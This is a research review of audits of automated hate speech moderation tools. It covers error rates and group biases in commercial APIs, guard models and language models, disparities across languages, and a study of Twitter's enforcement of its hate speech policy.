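| "No [group] deserves to die" | Acceptable | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
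| Neutral mention of a group | Acceptable | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |

Perspective caught nearly all the plain statements of hatred, but it also flagged most sentences that condemned hatred. SiftNinja did well on acceptable sentences mainly because it flagged so little, except for slurs, where it flagged reclaimed uses more often than insulting ones. All four tools got most of the reclaimed uses wrong, though the exact percentages are uncertain because the test suite included only 81 of them. The BERT models also missed more attacks on some groups, including women, than on others.

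### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They used four collections of posts. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse, while ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain more hate expressed through hints and stereotypes. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group.

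Each cell gives the false-positive rate followed by the miss rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 6% / 54% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% |

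OpenAI's miss rate of about 54% on ToxiGen is a correction of the paper's figure of 33.2%, which doesn't fit the paper's reported accuracy of 70.3%. With equal numbers of hateful and acceptable posts and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, that accuracy implies the higher miss rate.

Four of the five services missed more than half of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, partly because of their thresholds. Perspective missed 75%, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful sentences above acceptable ones and would have caught more with a lower threshold. On HateXplain its AUC was only 0.70, and no threshold would have worked well.

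Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Perspective measures toxicity, which includes ordinary rudeness, so a hate speech test can record a false positive when Perspective correctly recognises a rude comment.

A moderation tool's score on a dataset from its own developer can also overstate how well it works on other data. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which was published by its developer, Jigsaw, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

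### Over-moderated speech and missed attacks

The paper gives separate error rates for only a few groups. The most extreme rates are for Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Of those sentences, 200 were hateful and 200 were acceptable, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 acceptable ones.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the moderation services over-moderated speech about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, and often missed attacks on disabled, Asian and Latino people. The services also missed many subtle attacks on LGBTQ people.

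For most groups, the evidence is a version of AUC calculated on the group's posts mixed with an equal number drawn from the whole collection. For ToxiGen posts about LGBTQ people, Microsoft's service scored 0.49, no better than guessing, and Google's scored 0.57. OpenAI's scored 0.86 on those posts and between 0.82 and 0.93 across all eight groups, so large disparities between groups are avoidable on these posts.

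OpenAI scored 0.93 on posts about disabled people, and Amazon scored 0.96, its best result on Civil Comments, so both services ranked these posts well. If they still missed many attacks on disabled people, the threshold is a more likely cause than a failure to recognise the abuse.

The term swaps help separate the effect of a group's name from the effect of what people write about the group. The researchers used 34 terms in 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service. The average gap was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". If a service removed content that scored above 0.5, a gap of 0.24 would lead it to remove a harmless sentence about gay people when the same sentence about straight people scored 0.3.

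Terms for Muslims and Jews changed the scores from Amazon's service the most. Terms for Latino people usually produced lower scores than "white", which may help explain why attacks on them went undetected. Terms for women and Black people made little difference on average, so dialect, reclaimed slurs or subject matter probably explain the over-moderation of speech about Black people better than the word "Black" does.

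The researchers also used SHAP to identify which words contributed to individual errors. This method hides different combinations of words and estimates how much each word contributes to the score. Group names such as "gay" and "jews" were among the strongest contributors to wrongful flags. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences avoid being flagged.

Two of the researchers then read 928 supposed wrongful flags and 1,086 supposed misses. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's wrongful flags in the sample but 6% of Perspective's. The researchers also disagreed with some of the labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed wrongful flags to be hateful and 12% of Amazon's supposed misses to be acceptable. Some of the errors in the main table are therefore mistakes by annotators.

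*Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit by three members of the same team, covered the same services except Perspective. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, who presented it at a workshop in 2024, had already found over-moderation of speech about LGBTQ people and people of colour, and concluded that developers had mostly corrected biases concerning women. They also suspected that Amazon had trained its service on the Jigsaw comments it classified so well. The two audits share authors, methods and data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

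### Unequal flagging and in-group speech

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four moderation tools: OpenAI's, Google's, Clarifai's and Perspective. They compared the share of comments flagged across groups, not error rates. For OpenAI's tool, the gap between comments about heterosexual people and comments about people of other sexual orientations was 13.2 percentage points. The gaps were 7.4 points for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability.

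Sexual orientation produced the largest gap in all four services. That fits the term swaps, but different base rates may explain part of it.

Google's service looked the fairest on this measure, but it also flagged the largest share of comments, and its categories include subjects such as religion and health. A tool that flags nearly everything can't have large gaps between groups. Achara and Chhabra's own baseline also counts as fair, even though its verdicts are random.

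Gaps could widen when a comment was about two aspects of identity. Among comments about both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's ethnicity gap doubled to 10.4 points. Achara and Chhabra also compared 1,147 political comments from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums. In every service, the gap by political leaning was smaller than the gap by sexual orientation, though the base rates are again unknown.

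These tests also group posts by the people they mention, not by who wrote them. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) is an early study that did examine in-group speech. It draws on research on "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. A tool that scores posts only on their wording can rate such an insult as toxic even when it is friendly. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the study showed that Perspective systematically over-moderated LGBTQ speech and counter-speech.

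### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running, but its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone service of this kind.

The closure of Perspective API affects research as well as websites. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, describes how results changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. An audit from 2020 may therefore describe a different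 model from the one running in 2024, and nobody will be able to repeat tests of either version after the shutdown.

The team has released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a partial remedy. They note that OpenAI's moderation endpoint could cause the same problem, because the name "omni-moderation-latest" stays the same when the model behind it changes. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about the tool, and that closed competitors may be worse.

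### Do language models narrow the gaps?

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%. The improvement on counter-speech is particularly large. MiniMax, which the paper singles out for mistakes on sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, still judged 84% of them correctly, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020.

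Wang and Song compared the seven groups using the 421 templates that exist in identical form for each. Hy4's miss rate for hateful statements about women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the same statements about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two hateful statements about women.

The models' stated reasons also differed between groups. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A human reviewer would see these explanations, though they may not reveal how the model reached its decision.

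Giving the models a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't reliably lower their excess miss rates for women. Hy4's fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition didn't list immigrants, and adding it raised Hy4's excess miss rate for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Most gaps in false positives between groups disappeared when the test sentences differed only in the group they named. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of all acceptable sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On the matched sentences, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 sentences about Black people that GLM wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. GLM is therefore less biased against mentions of Black people than the raw figures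 suggest, but people who use reclaimed slurs can still have their posts wrongly removed.

HateCheck has been public since 2020, so these models may have seen it in training, which could partly explain their high accuracy. Exposure in training wouldn't easily explain the gap for women, though, because the suite contains the same templates for every group. All four models come from Chinese companies, and models from elsewhere may behave differently.

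*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on reclaimed slurs. It used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the community's majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero.

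About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly for chatbot conversations, so this task was unfamiliar, but a website that used it to moderate posts would get the same result.

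The comparison puts the tools at a disadvantage in one respect, because the annotators assumed that each author belonged to the group, which a tool can't determine from the text alone. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect missing information about the author, which a platform could sometimes supply.

Extra instructions helped only to a limited extent. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, another guard model, that reclaimed language was allowed, the average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model accepted more harmless posts but also became more likely to let real abuse through.

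Several of the models in this audit, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Newer systems have clearly improved on short, explicit sentences that mention a group. The evidence on speech by members of a group is much less encouraging. It includes the results on reclaimed slurs and Törnberg's finding that nearly all the language models tested penalized African American English.

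### From test posts to real traffic

Even an accurate audit doesn't give the error rates on a live website. Hartmann and colleagues used datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and acceptable posts. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service had a false-positive rate of 7.5% and a miss rate of 8.1%, so about 92% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates on 10,000 posts, 1% of them hateful, it would catch 92 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 740 acceptable ones, so only 11% of its flags would be correct.

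The error rates would probably change as well. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues tested overall performance only on posts that all annotators labeled the same way, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. HateCheck excludes ambiguous sentences by design. Real posts come with earlier messages and an author's history, which could make some of them easier to judge.

The threshold a website sets for flagging posts also affects the gaps between groups. Achara and Chhabra used a threshold of 0.5 in their main test, although Jigsaw recommends 0.7 or higher for Perspective. At 0.7, the gaps narrowed for Perspective but widened for Google's service. Jigsaw also advises against fully automatic removal, and a wrongful flag does less damage if a person reviews it before the post comes down.

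These audits cover only tools that outsiders can query. Facebook and Instagram use Meta's own system, so an audit of a commercial API can't show how often they wrongly remove one group's posts or leave up attacks on another.

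## Tests across languages

Most of the evidence so far comes from English. Large platforms apply their models to dozens of languages, but the models were trained on far more text in some languages than in others. About 64% of websites are in English, though only about 16% of the world's people speak it, according to *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a report from the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). Researchers call a language low-resource if it lacks good training data. Tamil counts as low-resource even though about 80 million people speak it.

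### Hate and its look-alikes in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared five freely available systems in eleven languages. They took the English sentences from HateCheck and the rest from its successor, Multilingual HateCheck, whose sentences native-speaking experts wrote or checked. Each language had about 140 statements of implicit hate, which contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and roughly 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as ones that quote abuse to condemn it. A system that relies on vocabulary will tend to misclassify both kinds.

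The simplest system was a word list, HurtLex, which flags any sentence containing a listed term. The next was a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5. The other three were guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. PolyGuard was trained on 17, including all eleven in the test.

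Each cell gives the percentage of harmless look-alikes flagged, followed by the percentage of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
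| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
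| Hindi (Latin script) | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The rates of wrongful flags are high because the harmless sentences are deliberately difficult. Ordinary posts would produce far fewer.

Sabadin and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well each system ranks implicit hate above the look-alikes, regardless of threshold. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. For yes-or-no judgements, the two measures are the same. The table below averages the results for the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi. The word list gives no scores, so its figures are also balanced accuracy.

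| | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine other languages | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 performed reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the human standard was unusually low because annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, a borderline case.

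The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages but did little better than guessing in Arabic and Hindi. The gap between the best and worst language therefore widened from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the larger one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard mostly just flagged less. A platform that upgraded to it would wrongly flag 29% of the Arabic look-alikes instead of 43%, but miss 63% of the implicit hate instead of 50%.

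All three guard models were designed to classify requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so this test falls outside their intended task. That could explain why PolyGuard flags so many quotations of hate, which a chatbot's developer might want to catch, but not why the models do so much worse in two of the eleven languages.

Two of the three authors co-founded and work at Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third is a senior adviser there. The measurements are fairly easy to check because the models, test sentences and code are public. The authors argue more broadly that moderation should judge what a message does, such as isolating a child from their parents, because such acts recur in every language while the words for them differ. The study didn't test this argument, which favours the company's approach.

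### How the worst-served language can look best

The word list flagged none of the Hindi sentences in Multilingual HateCheck, hateful or not. Those sentences are in Latin letters, which many people use to write Hindi online, while the list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so no word could match. This mismatch also gave the list its lowest false positive rate in any language.

The guard models showed the same pattern, but less completely. All three had their lowest false-positive rate and their highest miss rate in Hindi. A regulator who asked only for false-positive rates would conclude that Hindi speakers were treated best, but the models had failed to recognise much of the Hindi text, harmful or harmless. Miss rates alone can also mislead. PolyGuard missed only 1% of the implicit hate in English, but it flagged 61% of the harmless look-alikes.

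The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the Hindi hate, and it ranked sentences more accurately in Hindi than in any other language tested, so a classifier can detect Hindi hate written in Latin script. Sabadin and colleagues didn't test the same sentences in Devanagari, so their results don't show how much of the guard models' difficulty comes from the script.

A single threshold can also cause different errors in different languages. The classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so with the same threshold it wrongly flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese and missed more hate in French. Separate thresholds would only trade one kind of error for the other, because the classifier barely distinguishes hate from harmless sentences that resemble it in either language.

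Reports from users are just as hard to interpret when they cover only removals. Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The share who said a platform had removed or restricted their content was 58% in the Tamil group, 42% in the Quechua group, 41% in the Maghrebi Arabic group and 22% in the Kiswahili group. The low figure for Kiswahili could mean that platforms make fewer mistakes in it or that they moderate it less. Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua often went unmoderated, so the 42% probably includes many people whose affected posts were in Spanish.

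### How large a gap chance can produce

Reports that cover many languages tend to highlight the gap between the best and worst results. In practice, this gap is always above zero, even when a system treats every language alike. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of acceptable posts in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests 100 posts per language. The measured rates will vary around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten rates will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations below 10%, and the highest about 1.5 above it, so sampling error alone produces an expected gap of about 9 points.

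Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for different numbers of languages and cases. The table gives the expected gap in percentage points when the true error rate is 10% in every language.

| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

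Quadrupling the number of cases only halves the gap, and adding languages widens it. A company that extended its testing from five languages to twenty would appear less fair even if its model had not changed.

The usual way to express such uncertainty is a bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data and recomputing the gap, but it doesn't work here. In the simulations, intervals meant to contain the true gap 95% of the time never did so when that gap was zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the intervals contained it only 64–76% of the time.

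A permutation test avoids this problem. The researcher shuffles the verdicts among the languages thousands of times and records the gap each time. This shows how large a gap the same verdicts would produce if language made no difference. The real gap is evidence of a difference only if few of the shuffled gaps are as large.

If the error rate is 20% in one language and 10% in the others, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate in that language is 15%, the test needs about 800. Harmless and hateful posts each need that many, so a test in eleven languages would require about 4,400 posts to detect the 10-point difference and 17,600 to detect the 5-point one. Adding a separate comparison for another category, such as threats, would require a further set of the same size.

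These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and sentences from a shared template are not. The 140 or so statements of implicit hate in each language came from only about 20 templates, so a system that fails on one template gets several sentences wrong. Allowing for this made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large.

Even so, the differences in missed hate were far too large to be due to chance. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap between English and Hindi was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Excluding Hindi still left a gap of 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 expected. PolyGuard's gap was 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected.

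The same test weakens one of the paper's main claims, that apart from the special case of Hindi, PolyGuard performs worst in Arabic both at catching harmful content and at leaving harmless content alone. PolyGuard did flag more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. But its rates of wrongful flags differed across languages by 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a difference of about 12.6. The evidence that it wrongly flags more in Arabic is therefore weak, though there is good evidence that it misses more harmful content in Arabic.

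### Text that never reaches the model

Some languages are at a disadvantage before a model judges the text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary favours sequences that were common in the text used to build it. A frequent English word is often a single token, while a word with the same meaning in another language may take several. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

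Extra tokens make a text slower and more expensive to process, and they can push part of it past the input limit that many moderation systems set. If the limit is 64 tokens, and a post takes 60 tokens in English and 120 in another language, the model processes all of the English version but only about half of the other. It will miss an insult in the part that is cut off, or a closing sentence that condemns abuse quoted earlier in the post.

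Subasi and Chudziak looked for this effect in MTikGuard, a published research classifier for TikTok clips (not TikTok's own system). MTikGuard combines the video frames with a transcript of the speech followed by any words on screen, and its code cuts this text off after 64 tokens. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the system and tested it on 790 clips, of which 482 were in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 in a language the software couldn't identify.

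The median English clip kept 76.2% of its text, compared with 57.4% for the median Vietnamese clip. The difference was narrowly statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers attribute it to tokenization because Vietnamese took 6.9% more tokens per character and the amount of text did not differ significantly. But tokenization can explain only part of the difference, since the medians imply that the typical Vietnamese clip had about a third more tokens than the typical English one (112 versus 84). Most of that gap probably comes from longer texts in the Vietnamese clips, which the sample may be too small to detect as a significant difference.

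The researchers found no significant difference between languages in the final decisions, but the test had very little chance of finding one. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable clips that the classifier wrongly flags, and the group with no identified language had only twelve acceptable clips. The classifier wrongly flagged two of those twelve (16.7%) and four of the 46 acceptable English clips (8.7%). One fewer mistake would have lowered the smaller group's rate to 8.3%, slightly below the English rate. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they observed. The smaller group's true false-positive rate would have had to be 45–50% for the test to detect the gap reliably.

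Their result therefore shows neither that the classifier treats the languages equally nor that the cap causes wrong decisions. They didn't retrain the model with a higher cap to test its effect, which may be small in this system. When they removed the speech or the on-screen text, each group's error rates changed by no more than about two points, which suggests that the model relies mainly on the video. A longer cap would matter more in a system that judges text alone.

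A character limit covers more content in some languages than in others. Chinese, for example, needs far fewer characters than most languages. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text and that its published documentation omits this limit. The test sentences in *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) average about 16 characters in Mandarin and 62 in Tamil, so 501 characters would hold about 32 of the Mandarin sentences but only eight of the Tamil ones.

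### High toxicity scores for German

A moderation tool can be biased against a language even when training data for that language is plentiful. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. In a random sample of about 2.7 million tweets, the median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the other European countries.

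To test whether German speakers had written ruder tweets, the researchers used software to translate German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, which suggests that the drop did not come from machine translation softening the language. Most of these scores are far below any likely threshold for removal, but at the upper end, about four times as many tweets would have faced moderation in German as in translation.

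Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts as the cause and found no particular words that explained the scores. A handful of exact values made up more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault inside the model, but they couldn't trace it without access to the model. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, so later versions of Perspective may have behaved differently. German didn't stand out in the eleven-language comparison, which didn't include Perspective, so this appears to be a problem with one tool.

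### Tests made by native speakers

None of the eleven languages in that comparison is really low-resource, so Sabadin and colleagues think the comparison understates the disparities. Testing languages with less data usually requires native speakers to build the test first.

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages, including Hausa, Somali and Yorùbá, as hateful, abusive or neutral. The team had to recruit and train these speakers directly because the usual crowdwork sites had no annotators for these languages. Finding suitable tweets was also difficult. A search for abusive keywords in Hausa returned mostly harmless tweets, partly because a word's meaning can depend on the region. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

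The team then compared small models trained on these labels with general language models that saw at most 20 examples. They scored each model by F1, averaged over the three labels. The best small model averaged 78 out of 100, while GPT-4o averaged about 71 with 20 examples and 62 with none. None of the open general models averaged above 60.

The small model's advantage disappeared where it had few examples to learn from. The Yorùbá data contained only 150 hateful tweets, and the small model's F1 for detecting hate was 12, compared with 53 for GPT-4o. In Twi, a language of Ghana, only 180 of the 3,901 tweets were neutral, and the small model scored 91 on abusive tweets but only 40 on neutral ones. A platform that used it could wrongly remove a lot of ordinary speech.

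Ng and colleagues built tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted translations of 655 sentence templates, two native translators per language corrected them, and local experts chose which groups the sentences should name. The Philippine and Vietnamese tests include people living with HIV, for example, while the Thai test includes vulnerable workers. Native speakers then checked 16,415 finished sentences and accepted 13,579 (83%). They accepted only 72% of a sample of new sentences that a language model wrote, so machine-written tests are a poor substitute for templates corrected by people.

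The table gives F1 scores for several models. It shows two of them before and after fine-tuning (further training on up to 5,000 labelled social media posts per language).

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
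| Gemma, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 88.7 |
| Ministral | 66.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| Ministral, fine-tuned | 56.5 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 80.1 |

The twelve models in the study scored lowest on average in Tagalog and highest in Vietnamese, although the strongest models did worst in Thai. Most models classified explicit threats and slurs with few errors. The hardest sentences in every language were those that quote or refer to hate to condemn it. Fine-tuning helped with these, but several models still got more than half of them wrong.

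Mixed-language posts are largely missing from both benchmarks. Muhammad and colleagues discarded tweets that annotators judged to be in the wrong language, and Ng and colleagues kept each sentence mostly in one language. Many people in these countries switch between languages within a post, so the benchmarks probably overstate how well the models would handle real posts.

### Comparing the remedies

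Nobody has tested the main remedies against one another on the same posts, so any comparison has to be indirect.

Translating posts into English is probably the cheapest remedy, since a platform can then use the model it trusts most. It would have prevented many of Perspective's high scores for German. But translation can remove the detail that matters. If software translates *aboki* as "friend", any model or person who reads the result will miss the insult. According to Elswah and colleagues, some reviewers judged Tamil posts from English machine translations without knowing what the original language was. Former Quechua moderators said that harmful posts stayed up because the rules, which they received in Spanish, had no equivalent for the Quechua terms.

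Developers also train multilingual models on examples translated from English. Sabadin and colleagues note that both families of guard models they tested rely heavily on such data. That may be one reason for the weak results in Arabic and Hindi, but they didn't compare training on translations with training on text written by native speakers.

Training on data labelled by native speakers has the best experimental support. With it, small models led in most of the 15 African languages, and Gemma, an open model, outperformed OpenAI's o3 in Thai and Vietnamese. But unbalanced examples can make a model worse. The Indonesian training set had more than twice as many acceptable posts as hateful ones, and Ministral lost ten points after training on it. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) argue in *Think Outside the Data* that more data won't solve everything, and they also blame systemic problems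 in how companies build moderation tools. Their paper draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua.

Using a larger model often helps and requires no local work. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3 did better than every other model in all four Southeast Asian languages. The models that showed no progress in Arabic and Hindi had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so larger models might still help there. In Algerian Arabic, GPT-4o scored 74, compared with 69 for the best small model. Both o3 and GPT-4o are now well behind the best models, and newer ones may have narrowed these gaps further. A platform would still have to check each language separately, because the average across many languages can rise even if the weakest don't improve.

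Local reviewers can supply context that no model gets from the text, provided they know the particular dialect and place. CDT found Tunisian moderators reviewing posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well. Rules can also differ between countries that share a language. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania, where people also speak Kiswahili. The Tanzanian forum JamiiForums assigns moderators to content in their native language and follows each country's norms. Its three million users seem satisfied, but Elswah and colleagues doubt that the approach would work on a much larger platform. Following local norms can also silence people who challenge them, for example on LGBTQ issues.

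Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. Those checks would catch many wrongful flags, but they would miss attacks that the model scores as harmless, because those posts never reach a reviewer. The larger Qwen3Guard, for example, missed 77% of implicit hate in Hindi. To find such attacks, a platform has to give its reviewers a regular sample of the posts that the model let through in each language.

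## What has been observed on live platforms

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers set up themselves. To learn how a platform moderates content in practice, they need a sample of its ordinary posts and a record of what happened to each one. Twitter gave researchers enough data for this until it changed owners in late 2022. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues used that data in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which they believe is the first global audit of how a major platform enforces its hate speech policy.

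### One day of tweets

The team started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, which other researchers had saved about ten minutes after each was posted. It drew 12 samples of 45,000 original tweets each, one for each of eight languages and one each for users in the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Two thirds of each sample was random, and the rest favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and shares. Three native speakers judged each of the 540,000 tweets against Twitter's policy. They agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.50), and the lead author rechecked every tweet that any of them had called hateful.

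On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day in total. By February 2023, five months after they were posted, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples (20.4%) had been deleted or had disappeared with a suspended account.

Even the 20% probably overstates what Twitter did. Its records show when it suspended an account, but not whether Twitter or the author deleted an individual tweet. Suspensions account for only 8.6 of the 20.4 percentage points. Twitter also suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet, compared with 8.2% of the other users.

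Scam tweets disappeared much more often, 56% of the time. After adjusting for language and for features of the tweet and its author, Tonneau and colleagues found that a scam was 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than a neutral tweet. For hate, the difference was at most about 3 points. They also report a large difference for adult content, but it depends heavily on Turkish tweets, which made up 395 of the 635 adult tweets that disappeared. In the four country samples, adult tweets disappeared about as often as hateful ones (15% of each).

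Violent hate, such as calls to kill members of a group, did not disappear more often than other hate. But only 60 tweets were violent, 12 of which were gone, so the comparison could have detected only a difference of about 15 points or more. Half a million labelled tweets were also too few to show whether Twitter enforced its policy equally across languages. Removal rates ranged from 9% in Portuguese (3 of 32 hateful tweets) to 26% in English (15 of 58), but the smallest gaps the study could detect were 18 to 26 points.

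The tweets predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, but the check in February 2023 came after it. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mostly to the old management, because the old moderation team stayed for roughly the first month and most enforcement probably happens early. Reversed suspensions don't explain the result. Among nearly 400,000 users in the data, the researchers found only 31 whose suspensions the new owner had lifted, and none of those users' sampled tweets were hateful. The removal figures may not reflect how X enforces its rules today.

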